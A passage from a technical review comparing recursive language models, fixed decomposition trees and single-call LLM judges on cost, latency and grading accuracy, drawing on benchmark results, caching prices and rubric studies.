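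Greater depth lowered this model's score on OOLONG to 26.0 at depth 2 and 32.0 at depth 3, both below its score with a single call. The researchers attribute such losses to syntax errors in the model's code, since each sub-RLM can make the same kinds of error. A fixed tree does not have this problem because no model writes its code.

Other researchers had similar trouble with RLMs. In tests for *Forethought* (2026), 18% to 34% of RLM runs with the open model GPT-OSS-120B ended in errors. The reported pass rates exclude these runs. If a third of runs fail, a reported pass rate of 80% means that only about 53% of all runs gave a correct answer.

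A model can also answer after reading only part of its input, which would be more dangerous in an evaluation because it is harder to notice. On one OOLONG question, Qwen3-Coder wrote code that classified at most 1,000 of the 3,182 lines. Its answer was right, and a sample is often enough to show which of two categories is more common. But a judge that certified a codebase as free of security flaws after checking a third of it would be giving false assurance. An evaluator can catch this by inspecting the model's code, which shows what was skipped.

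The context window affects the CodeQA result too. GPT-5's limit was 272,000 tokens and some of the repositories were far larger, so the single call's score of 24.0 includes questions whose repositories did not fit. A model with a window of a million tokens could accept more of the repositories whole. OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs fit easily, so they are fairer comparisons.

OOLONG-Pairs has a different weakness as a guide to evaluation. In the failed Qwen3-Coder run, 131 users met the condition by the model's count, which makes 8,515 pairs. A single call has to write out every pair, while an RLM can classify each line and then generate the list with a loop at no extra cost. A judge would gain little from this because it usually returns a short verdict. Checking a report for contradictions also involves pairs, but code can't tell from a label on each chapter whether two chapters conflict. A model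 would have to compare them, and each comparison would cost money.

These tasks, like MRCR and GraphWalks, all specify what to find, so savings such as the one on the festival question may not carry over to open-ended evaluation.

### Tests with other models

The single-call scores above come from a 2025 model, and long-context performance has improved a great deal since. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) reports a later comparison using a small model, GPT-5-mini. Its system runs RLMs in a chain, and each new root model starts with a fresh context and works from saved results. The chained system scored 92% on RULER, a set of retrieval tests, compared with 87% for a direct call. It also scored higher on BABILong (59% compared with 44%) and LongBench v2 (52% compared with 41%). It cost between 21 and 44 cents per task on average. The paper describes the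 direct call as a simpler reference point, not a baseline matched for computation, so the gain could come from using more computation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that are hard because they need many linked steps of reasoning. The RLM scored 50.6 overall, against 38.7 for a single call. It did far better on chess and logic, but it scored only 5.6 in mathematics, against 26.0 for the single call, and 11.0 in computer science, against 40.4.

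The researchers then instructed the RLM to split each problem by listing the small questions and their dependencies, sending each question to a separate call, and checking every answer before using it. Its overall score rose to 65.6, and it now did better than the single call in every subject. Similar advice lowered the single call's score to 28.6. A good plan evidently helped only when separate calls could carry it out, and GPT-5.2 did not reliably find that plan on its own. Evaluators who know the material therefore have a reason to design at least part of the decomposition by hand.

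### Short documents

Recursion can also reduce accuracy. *SEER* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how models can read long documents as images, but it also compares an RLM with direct reading on seven question-answering tasks. The RLM used a version of the small model Qwen3-8B that Zhang and colleagues had trained on 1,000 examples of RLM runs, while the direct reader was the ordinary Qwen3-8B. The lengths in the table are approximate averages from another model's token counts.

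| Task | Average tokens | Direct reading | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFieldQA, Chinese | 4,100 | 60.64 | 50.72 |
| Qasper | 5,100 | 43.86 | 35.61 |
| MultiFieldQA, English | 7,000 | 47.61 | 43.58 |
| 2WikiMQA | 7,200 | 73.62 | 61.74 |
| HotpotQA | 12,900 | 65.60 | 51.84 |
| MuSiQue | 15,700 | 47.32 | 38.04 |
| NarrativeQA | 29,900 | 27.08 | 16.65 |

The RLM scored lower on all seven, by an average of almost 10 points. Xu, Zhai and colleagues suggest that splitting a document can break up chains of evidence across passages. HotpotQA and MuSiQue depend on such chains, but the RLM also scored lower on Qasper, where the questions are about a single research paper.

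They do not treat the result as evidence against RLMs in general, because these documents fit in one window and the method's reported strengths are on far longer inputs. This agrees with the GPT-5 results, in which the RLM was consistently ahead only above about 16,000 tokens. Six of the seven average lengths are below that. The exception is NarrativeQA, where the RLM did worst relative to direct reading, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

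The settings may have contributed. The RLM had at most eight rounds of code and 2,048 tokens of output per call, and Zhang and colleagues had found that small models with weak coding skills, and reasoning models with too few output tokens, made poor RLMs. The two methods also used differently trained versions of the model, and the comparison does not include the RLM's cost. Still, these results give little reason to use recursion for a document of a few thousand tokens.

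### Returning to a fixed plan

If the trouble comes from letting a model write its own control code, one solution is to have ordinary software control the recursion. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called lambda-RLM that does this. It keeps the input in a variable, and the software splits it and runs the recursion. One model call picks the task type, such as search, counting or summarising, from a menu. A planner then sets the number of pieces and the size of the leaves. After that, the model only processes the leaves and, for some tasks, merges the results.

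This is close to the fixed trees of earlier sections, and it makes the work predictable. Suppose the input has n tokens, each split makes k pieces, and splitting stops once a piece has at most t tokens. The number of levels, d, is the logarithm of n/t to base k, rounded up. The system then makes:

k^d + 1 calls

An input of 128,000 tokens split in two until the pieces have 32,000 tokens has two levels, so it needs four leaf calls and one call to choose the task type. The formula leaves out any merging that a model does. If code does all the merging, the cost of the leaf calls is at most:

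(n × k / t) × the price of one leaf call

The cost therefore grows roughly in proportion to the input, and the user can calculate it before starting. The proof reasonably assumes that every leaf call finishes and that a longer call never costs less than a shorter one. A free-form RLM has no comparable limit on cost.

The accuracy theorem is much weaker. Let A be the chance that a leaf call is right and M the chance that a level of merging preserves a right answer. If every leaf has to be right and errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is at least:

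A^(n × k / t) × M^d

This bound falls exponentially, as a single call's accuracy does, because the exponent on A grows in proportion to n. The paper concludes from it that recursive accuracy falls more slowly, as a power of the input's length. That would require the exponent to be the number of levels instead of the number of leaves, as if only the calls on one path to the root had to be right.

The paper's model of long inputs leads to an even less favourable result for splitting. It assumes that a single call has accuracy a × r^(n/K), where a is the model's best accuracy, r is a decay factor below 1, and K is the context window. A leaf of t tokens then has accuracy a × r^(t/K). Multiplying the accuracies of all n/t leaves gives:

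a^(n/t) × r^(n/K)

The second factor is the same as for the single call, so splitting does not reduce the loss from length. The first factor is smaller whenever a is below 1. Under these assumptions, a tree that needs every leaf to be right cannot be more accurate than a single call that fits in the window. A tree can be more accurate if single-call accuracy falls faster with length than assumed here, as in the fidelity framework, or if the answer depends on only one leaf. With one relevant leaf and perfect merging, accuracy stays at A regardless of input length.

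Roy and colleagues also prove that splitting the input in two minimises their upper limit on cost, but this split is apparently not the most accurate. Their worked example uses five pieces, and they attribute some of the errors in a later test to splits into only two. In that test, choosing the number of pieces at random lowered Qwen3-8B's OOLONG score from 48.3 to 31.5.

The measured results favour the fixed plan more clearly than the theory does. Roy and colleagues ran nine open models on S-NIAH, OOLONG, OOLONG-Pairs and CodeQA. The table shows the average score across the four tasks for four of these models.

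| Model | Single call | Free-form RLM | lambda-RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 13.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 36.1 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.2 | 55.3 | 57.9 |

Lambda-RLM beat the free-form RLM in 29 of 36 combinations of model and task. It won all 12 with the weakest models but only 6 of 12 with the strongest. Four of its seven losses were on CodeQA, where Llama 3.1 405B scored 62.1 when it wrote its own code and 55.7 with Lambda-RLM's fixed plan. Roy and colleagues think that a capable model does better there by splitting code by function or rereading it. The fixed plan's accuracy advantage may shrink as models get better at programming, but its cost would still be predictable.

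The single-call scores in this study look too low to show how much splitting helps. Llama 3.3 70B scored 22.6 at finding an item in texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, whereas the similar Llama 3.1 70B looked up values with 91% accuracy at 64,000 tokens in the 2025 divide-and-conquer experiments. The gap is surprising because the tests are similar, though not identical. The published algorithm sends any input that fits in the model's window to the model unsplit. Most inputs fit the larger models' windows, so lambda-RLM should have scored about the same as a single call on them, but it scored much higher, and the paper does not explain why.

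The only evidence on price is one worked example. Lambda-RLM answered an OOLONG question correctly with six calls for 17 cents, and Roy and colleagues contrast this with a free-form run that cost $1.12 and failed. But that run, the Qwen3-Coder failure described above, was on OOLONG-Pairs, a harder task. The free-form run on a comparable counting question was correct and cost 38 cents, which makes the fixed plan cheaper by about half instead of 85%.

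### Equal budgets

None of these experiments gives the single call as large a budget as the recursive system. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) controls the budget more carefully, but it compares two ways of directing a group of calls rather than a group with a single call. In both of its systems, a controller assigns work to other model calls, called workers. One controller chooses each action in a single step, with the full history of the run in its context. The other keeps a short account of progress and goes through four stages each time: it assesses what the workers have found, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends out the chosen work with the earlier results each worker needs.

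The four-stage controller and the simpler controller had the same limit on model calls, including their own. The limit was 100 calls for mathematics and reasoning problems and 1,200 for ProgramBench, which tests whether agents can reconstruct programs. The four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the benchmark. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, it passed 71.5% of tests, compared with 63.7% for the simpler controller and 58.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

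Better organisation can therefore improve results without raising the call limit. The gains are modest compared with those in the RLM experiments, which suggests that some of the RLM's advantage may come from extra computation, although the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison. Dahal and colleagues also point out that runs with the same call limit can differ in price, because one call can be much longer than another and an agent may stop before reaching the limit.

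They also found that the overhead can lower scores when the budget is small. Each cycle needs at least four control calls, so one cycle to assign the work and another to finish would use at least eight. The regulator's whole tree needs only 16 calls, so the simple plan is probably the better use of the money for a job of that size.

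## Latency

Latency, the wait for a verdict, depends on the longest chain of calls that must run in order (the critical path), not on the total number of calls. If every call takes 3 seconds, the 2021 book tree takes about 11 minutes when its calls run one at a time, but 12 seconds when all the calls on each level run at once. A single pass over the same book also takes about 12 seconds if the model does not reason before answering.

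### The critical path

Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, define the critical path by running time. If each call has a time and a price, then:

latency = the largest total time along any chain of dependent calls

cost = the total price of all calls

A call outside the critical path adds to the price but not to the latency. In tests on school mathematics problems, sampling several answers independently and taking the most common one cost 0.19 cents per question and took 10.6 seconds. GDesigner, a system in which several agents pass messages to one another, cost 0.18 cents and took 32.3 seconds.

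For the designs compared here, latency comes down to three formulas:

calls in sequence: the sum of all the call times

calls in parallel: the number of levels × the time per call

single pass: the time to read the input + the time to write the answer

The second formula assumes that all calls take equally long and that the provider accepts any number of them at once.

The 2021 tree had 224 calls on four levels. Each call used context carried over from the previous call on its level, so it had to wait for that call to finish. The table shows how much of the latency comes from this dependency, assuming 3 seconds per call.

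| How the book tree runs | Longest chain of calls | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 224 | 11.2 minutes |
| Carried-over context, with higher calls starting as soon as their inputs are ready | 203 | 10.2 minutes |
| Context carried only within each group of ten leaves | 13 | 39 seconds |
| No carried-over context | 4 | 12 seconds |

The third row is a compromise that Wu and colleagues did not test. The first leaf in each group would have no information about the story so far, but the other nine would have some. The wait would be about a sixteenth as long as with full context.

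### Why parallel calls take longer than the formula

A level finishes only when its slowest call does. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, measured this in a tutoring system structured as a small tree, where three calls work on a student's question at the same time and a fourth merges their answers. With ten students using the system on Google's standard service, each of the three calls took a median of about 3 seconds, but the median wait for all three was 4 seconds.

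The effect grows with the number of calls. If call times are independent, one call in five takes longer than the median wait for three parallel calls, but only about one in 290 takes longer than the median wait for 200 leaves. Rare delays therefore become routine. If one call in a hundred takes 30 seconds instead of 3, at least one of the 200 leaves will be slow in 87% of runs, and one slow leaf raises the tree's latency from 12 seconds to 39.

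Heavy use also slows individual calls. On the standard service, the tutoring system's median response time rose from 4.1 seconds with one user to 9.3 with 40. Google's priority service, at 1.8 times the price, kept it between 3.5 and 4.0 seconds with up to 50 users. Fifty users generate at most 150 parallel calls, fewer than the leaves of one book tree, so a tree that sends all its leaves at once could slow its own calls.

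Many systems therefore limit how many calls run at once. With a limit of 16, the book tree without carried-over context needs 17 rounds of calls, 13 for the leaves and four for the levels above, which take 51 seconds in total. Measured speedups can be smaller than this arithmetic predicts. *TreeThink* (2026), a software library that searches for mathematical proofs, ran about 3.5 times faster with four calls at once, but only 8 times faster with 16.

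Some work cannot run in parallel. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) estimates that scoring five research papers takes 154.8 seconds one at a time and 53.3 seconds all at once. The speedup is 2.9 times rather than five because two preparatory steps together take 28 seconds either way.

Uneven pieces cause a similar problem. If one chapter of the regulator's report takes 30 seconds to check and the other eleven take 3 each, splitting those eleven further saves no time. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) makes this point about research agents that hand out work to helpers. It also warns against judging such systems by speedup (total work divided by the critical path), because redundant helpers raise that ratio without shortening the wait.

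Parallel agents can be slower than a single agent. *SquidAgent* (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to repeated exploration, since each parallel agent has to learn a project's conventions before it can start, while a single agent learns them only once. Judges of separate files in a codebase would have the same problem. An earlier call could prevent this by writing a guide for all of them, but it would add one call to the critical path.

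### How long a single pass takes

Epoch AI, a research group, measured reading times by sending long prompts to several models with reasoning turned off and timing the wait for the first token of the answer. The table uses curves that Epoch fitted to these measurements. The longest prompts for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models had 850,000 to 900,000 tokens, so the figures for those models at a million tokens are extrapolated slightly.

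| Model | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 seconds | 14.2 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 seconds | 22.6 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 seconds | 13.4 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 seconds | 23.7 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 seconds | 33.6 seconds |

Models processed input considerably more slowly in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives about 15 seconds for 128,000 tokens and a minute for a million. Based on Epoch AI's curve, GPT-6 Astra needs about 4 seconds for 128,000 tokens.

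The measurements also hint at how the closed models handle long inputs. For GPT-5.6 Terra, 10,000 extra tokens add 0.07 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds to one of a million, as expected with ordinary attention. For Claude Sonnet 5, they add 0.13 seconds at both lengths, which suggests that it relies much less on ordinary attention. The data for Opus 5 were too noisy to rule out some increase with prompt length.

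Models often take longer to write their output than to read their input. In Shi and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, single calls wrote an average of 280 tokens in 5.4 seconds, and one multi-agent system took 81 seconds to write about 4,100 tokens on its critical path. Both rates are about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a 400-token summary takes 8 seconds to write. GPT-6 Astra would take about 4 seconds to read a 120,000-token book, so the single pass would take about 12 seconds in total.

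The parallel tree's 12-second figure is less realistic because longer summaries take longer to write. If every summary reaches its maximum length, the four calls on the critical path write a total of 1,088 tokens, which takes about 22 seconds. Splitting the input reduces latency only if the lower levels finish before a single pass could read and reason about the whole input. For an average book, reading takes so little time that splitting can save almost none.

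Recursive decomposition is more likely to save time when the input is a million tokens long. If parallel calls on 10,000-token chunks each write a 500-token note, the merging call could start writing its answer after about 14 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for a single pass with GPT-6 Astra.

Reasoning increases the tree's speed advantage. At late-2026 prices, 13 calls that each use 1,000 reasoning tokens cost about as much as a single pass that uses 20,000. At 50 tokens per second, the tree would take about a minute and the single pass almost seven, because 12 of the 13 calls can reason at the same time while the single pass has to write all its reasoning in one sequence.

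### Run times of recursive language models

In an RLM, the root model has to wait for the results of one round of code before it can write the next. Even if all the calls within a round run in parallel, the latency is at least:

the sum, over all rounds, of (the root call + the slowest sub-call)

The original RLM experiments were slower because Zhang and colleagues ran every call in sequence. In one published run, code that classified 794 lines in batches of 100 took 77 seconds, or about 10 seconds per batch. Running the eight batches in parallel might have taken little more than 10 seconds. Sequential sub-calls were also the main reason the slowest runs took extremely long. Zhang and colleagues were confident that better software would fix this, and suggested time limits for the rare extreme cases.

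*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the earlier work with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The tasks were simple retrieval (S-NIAH) and counting over a whole list (OOLONG, with inputs of about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens). Wang ran each condition once, on 20 samples.

| Task and model | Direct call | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
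| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds with a direct call, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Depth 2 was about 96 times slower than a direct call, on a task that DeepSeek already did perfectly. Kimi K2's highest average time was 545.5 seconds per question, at depth 2.

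Between depth 1 and depth 2, DeepSeek's time on S-NIAH almost quadrupled even though its token use fell from 25,200 to 20,100. Wang attributes the long runs to chains of sub-calls that kept checking answers the model already had. One OOLONG run lasted over 12 minutes and produced only 11,715 tokens. In a 260-second run on S-NIAH, DeepSeek answered with the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics instead of an answer from the text.

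DeepSeek's rise from 0.0 to 42.1 on OOLONG overstates the benefit of recursion. According to the paper's appendix, the model found the answers in the direct calls but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. It is therefore unknown how much, if at all, recursion improved the model's reasoning.

Formatting also affects Kimi K2's results, but in the opposite direction. As an RLM, it often returned a line of code instead of the answer, so its fall from 86.6 to 60.0 may be partly due to bad formatting. An evaluator would still have received an unusable verdict, in one case after 20 minutes. The further drop to 55.0 at depth 2 is about one question out of 20. With GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues found no general loss of accuracy at greater depth, so the harm probably varies with the model.

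The slowdown is much too large to be explained by the small sample, but shorter times are possible. Wang used the published RLM software and describes the sub-calls as running one after another. Running them in parallel would save time when the model classifies separate batches, but not when it repeatedly checks the same answer.

Better control of the recursion reduces latency. Roy and colleagues used lambda-RLM, which follows a fixed plan, and reduced average latency by a factor of 3.3 to 4.1 compared with a free-form RLM. On OOLONG-Pairs, the factor was 6.2. Training can also help. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on examples of RLM runs was more than three times faster than the untrained version because it made fewer mistakes.

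### When the wait matters

Latency matters most when other work has to wait for the verdict. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a batch of outputs, a judge scores them, and the scores determine the next update. The judge can score a batch in parallel, but the updates happen in order. Over 1,000 updates, a 12-second judge adds 3.3 hours of waiting and an 11.2-minute judge adds almost eight days. Some training systems reduce the wait by generating new outputs while earlier ones are being scored, though the new outputs then come from a slightly outdated model. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by using a reward model that scored each summary directly, without a tree of judgements.

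Latency also constrains live monitoring of an agent. A monitor that must approve each action delays every step. If the monitor doesn't block actions, the agent keeps acting until the monitor raises an alarm. An agent that acts every 10 seconds would take 67 more actions during an 11.2-minute evaluation.

A single pass suits this job better than its reading times suggest, because the record changes little between checks. With prompt caching, the provider processes only the new text at the end. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 4,300 coding-agent sessions in which the median call had 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones. The paper's own timings for a small Llama model with a 130,000-token prompt imply that caching cuts the wait for the first token by a factor of about 30. Recursive decomposition can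 reuse earlier notes too, but it still has to process the new leaf and then update each level above it, which takes four sequential calls in a tree as tall as the 2021 one.

For an offline audit, such as a regulator's review of a finished report, 11 minutes makes little difference when a person needs 12 hours to read a book. Auditing 1,000 books need not take much longer than auditing one, because the trees for different books can run in parallel.

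Auditors who can wait may also pay less. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 at half price to customers who submitted requests in batches for later processing. Auditors using a tree have to submit each level as a separate batch, since the higher calls need the results of the lower ones. If every batch took a day, a single pass would take one day and the four-level tree without carried-over context would take four. With carried-over context, the chain of 203 calls would take more than six months.

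## Grading one criterion at a time or all at once

Grading each criterion in a separate call adds little latency, but it is expensive because every call must include the material being graded. Prompt caching now removes most of the extra cost. On short texts, recent judges are about as accurate when they grade all the criteria in one call, but on long agent records they can be much less accurate that way.

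### Paying for the same text many times

Suppose a judge has to check 100 criteria against a submission of 100,000 tokens, and input costs $5 per million tokens. Checking all the criteria in one call processes the submission once, for $0.50. Checking each criterion in a separate call processes it 100 times, or 10 million tokens, for $50. If the first call costs the full price and caching reduces the cost of each of the other 99 to a tenth of that, the total is $5.45.

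Caching is possible because the intermediate results a model computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The provider can store these results and load them when a later request starts with the same text. The submission has to come before the criterion in every request, because the match has to begin at the first token and requests that start with different criteria can reuse almost nothing.

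Storing the text also costs money. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. Later calls pay a tenth of the input price for stored text on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. If w is the multiplier for storing and r the multiplier for reuse, the input for k separate calls costs this many times as much as processing the submission once:

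w + (k − 1) × r

The table applies this to the 100 criteria, with five-minute storage.

| Claude model | One joint call | 100 separate calls, cached | 100 separate calls, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $0.50 | $5.58 | $50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.40 | $2.48 | $40 |
| Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $2.98 | $80 |

Counting the judge's output, which the figures leave out, narrows the gap further. If the judge writes 300 tokens about each criterion, the output costs $1.20 with Fable 5.2 in either design, bringing the total to $2.00 for the joint call and $4.18 for the cached separate calls. With caching on Fable 5.2, the input for the 12 separate checks on the regulator's report costs only about 1.5 times as much as processing the report once.

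The discount depends on timing. The provider has to process the submission once before it can reuse anything, so the evaluator should send one call first and the other 99 after it, which makes the critical path two calls long. If all 100 went out together, each might be billed at the storage price, and the Opus 4.6 bill would be $62.50. When Anthropic introduced caching, Willison (2024) noted that each reuse restarts the cache's five-minute lifetime, and that an application with longer gaps between requests would lose money. At the time, Google charged for storage by the hour, at $4.50 per million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, or 45 cents an hour for this submission.

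Long submissions can also cross a price threshold. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a request of over 100,000 tokens is billed at five times the normal rates, and cached text counts towards the threshold. The input for 100 cached calls therefore costs about 10 cents for a 90,000-token submission and 61 cents for a 110,000-token one.

Measured savings from caching are smaller than the best case. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that explores a codebase and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for grading solutions to a programming task. The median cost of a rubric was 90 cents without caching and 29 cents with it, a factor of about 3.1. However, these figures come from separate runs in which the agent explored differently, and repricing one set of calls without the caching discount gave a factor of 4.6.

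Caching can also fail to lower the cost of the text being graded. The software that Rao and Callison-Burch used put each criterion before that text. With GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly every separate call got the discount only on the fixed instructions at the start. OpenAI billed almost all the other input as cache storage, at 25% above the normal input price, so caching made the graded texts slightly more expensive.

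### What tree-shaped rubrics cost

PaperBench, whose rubrics average about 416 leaves per paper, reports its costs in unusual detail. Starace and colleagues tested several models as judges by comparing their grades with human grades on attempts to replicate five papers. They based the cost of human grading on 12 hours of work at $100 an hour.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
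| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | taken as correct | $1,200 |

The o3-mini judge was much better value than o1, but its accuracy varied with the kind of requirement. Its F1 was 0.94 when it checked whether results matched the paper's and 0.72 when it checked whether the code was correct. Random grading had an F1 of 0.49.

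Grading one submission with o3-mini took about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, at an estimated cost of $66. Each leaf therefore took roughly 120,000 input tokens and cost 16 cents. Even if an output token costs five times as much as an input token, input accounts for five-sixths of the cost. Much of the input is repeated, since every grading call includes the whole paper and up to ten code files, or all the files if they fit. The estimate multiplies tokens by list prices, so it excludes any savings from caching.

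Starace and colleagues also tried a coarser tree. They joined all the requirements below a chosen depth in each branch into one text, and the judge gave that text a score between 0 and 1. For one submission, on a paper whose full tree has 361 leaves, cutting the tree at depth 3 reduced the cost of grading by a factor of ten and barely changed the overall score. This is weak evidence, because errors in different branches can cancel in the overall score, and the researchers saw other cases where the method did poorly. They expect coarser trees to work better as models improve, since a more reliable judge needs the requirements split less finely.

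The cost of running the judge also excludes writing the rubric tree. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks and many tens of hours of labour to develop with one of the paper's original authors. Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 could not yet write reliable rubrics on their own. By 2026 the repository agent was writing a rubric for 29 cents, though for a single programming task rather than a whole paper. Its judge then graded each solution in one call, at a median cost of about half a cent, so writing the rubric cost as much as grading 56 solutions.

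*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, uses trees with more structure. The designer marks each node as critical or non-critical. Failing a critical check fails everything above it that depends on it, while failing a non-critical one only lowers the score. The designer also marks whether checks run in parallel or in sequence. For example, if an agent had to find a product and then report its price, the judge could skip the price check when the product was wrong. A judge can therefore save calls by stopping early on poor answers, though good answers still need every check. PaperBench's trees do not record exactly which requirements depend on which, and Starace and colleagues suggest adding this.

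These extra settings give the designer more chances to make mistakes. Human reviewers of the Mind2Web 2 rubrics looked at how each tree split the task, the order of its nodes, the wording of the judge's instructions and how scores combine. They had to justify every rating in writing.

When submissions are short, input is a small part of the cost. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) describes juries of five models that judge one criterion at a time. A jury of leading models cost 6.4 cents per criterion. It generated 23,000 of the 28,400 tokens it used, so caching the input could save very little. A jury of small models cost 0.19 cents per criterion, but its verdicts differed from the larger models' too often for it to replace that jury.

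### Separate and joint grading on the same criteria

Separate calls may be more accurate because the judge handles one question at a time. In a joint call, the judge's opinion on one criterion can influence its verdicts on the others, as in the halo effect among human raters. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of responses to images and text, explains that the model writes its verdicts one after another, so later verdicts can depend on earlier ones and the judge becomes more likely to favour the same response on every criterion.

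Rao and Callison-Burch ran the most thorough cost comparison, using three inexpensive models from 2026 as judges on nine sets of human-labelled texts. Each judge graded the same criteria both one at a time and all at once.

| Judge | 5,003 separate calls | 1,021 joint calls | Verdicts that differed | Verdicts that changed when joint calls were repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
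| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Grading each criterion separately used 4.9 times as many calls as grading them all at once, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. This is because most of the money went on output, which a judge has to produce for every criterion either way. Many verdicts changed between the two methods, but repeating the all-at-once grading changed more than half as many.

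On the short texts tested, the extra calls needed to grade each criterion separately made little difference to accuracy overall. Of the 27 combinations of judge and text set, the difference was reliably within five points in 16 and clear in only four. Joint grading was about six points better for Luna and Gemini on essays by language learners. Separate grading was 5.3 points better for Luna on long answers to questions and 4.5 points better for Gemini on chatbot replies.

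Grading several criteria at once can lower accuracy much more on long agent records than on shorter reports. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on 2,458 pass-or-fail criteria with human labels. Some criteria applied to research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and others to records of coding agents averaging 49,400. With one criterion per call, the best judge had a balanced accuracy of 94.7 out of 100 on the reports and 89.4 on the coding records, close to the human reference scores of 94.5 and 90.5. Putting two to five criteria in each call lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on the reports, but by as much as 35 points on the coding records.

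A likely reason is that each criterion needs different evidence. To check a rule about tool use, a judge may have to go through every tool call in the record, and in a joint call it has to do several such searches at once. The coding records also contain failed attempts and later repairs, so the judge often needs more than one passage to settle a criterion.

Older models had trouble with joint grading even on short texts. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges rank the same items and runs from −1 to 1. When GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions, agreement was 0.464 with a separate call for each question and 0.167 with one call for all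 of them. Llama's figures were almost the same. In joint calls, both models heavily favoured "yes".

On student essays, the difference was much smaller. Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of 13 criteria, and never significantly worse. GPT-4o did better with separate calls on six and with joint calls on four. Grading by criteria was not always the best choice. On the instruction-following task, GPT-4o agreed with people more closely, at 0.536, when both gave a single overall score.

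Small models seem to lose the most accuracy when they grade all criteria at once. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), joint grading lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 marked more criteria as met, especially near the start and middle of the list, while the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS changed much less. The less accurate verdicts had only a limited effect on the work that used them.

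*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports the opposite result. Twelve judges graded responses in several languages on criteria such as truthfulness and safety. When the judges had to explain their verdicts, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower than joint calls on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible verdicts. Without explanations, the gap was only 0.2 points. Asking for explanations raised joint scores by 1.4 points and lowered separate scores by 1.5, with the largest drop on truthfulness. This pattern suggests that the explanations caused the loss more than the separate calls did, though it is unclear why explaining a verdict would hurt a judge that has only one criterion to consider.

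The length of the material and the strength of the judge explain most of the remaining conflict. Joint grading works about as well as separate grading when a capable model can easily find the evidence for every criterion, but it does worse when the evidence is scattered or the model is weak. Peng and colleagues put at most five criteria in a call, and Rao and Callison-Burch put only about ten, so the 80-cent joint call for 100 criteria may be much less accurate than either study suggests.

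With caching, the case for grading long records on all criteria at once is weak. On Fable 5.2, processing a coding record for five separate calls costs only 1.35 times as much as processing it once. Grading all five criteria in one call would save about a quarter of the input cost but risk a large loss of accuracy.

Putting several submissions in one call is risky for similar reasons. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compared verdicts on the same items graded alone and in groups. Even after a majority vote over 15 random groupings, 8.4% to 17.8% of the verdicts differed from those on single items. Star ratings, an easier task, changed much less. They recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and using a cached prefix to recover most of the cost.

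### Splitting claims to check facts

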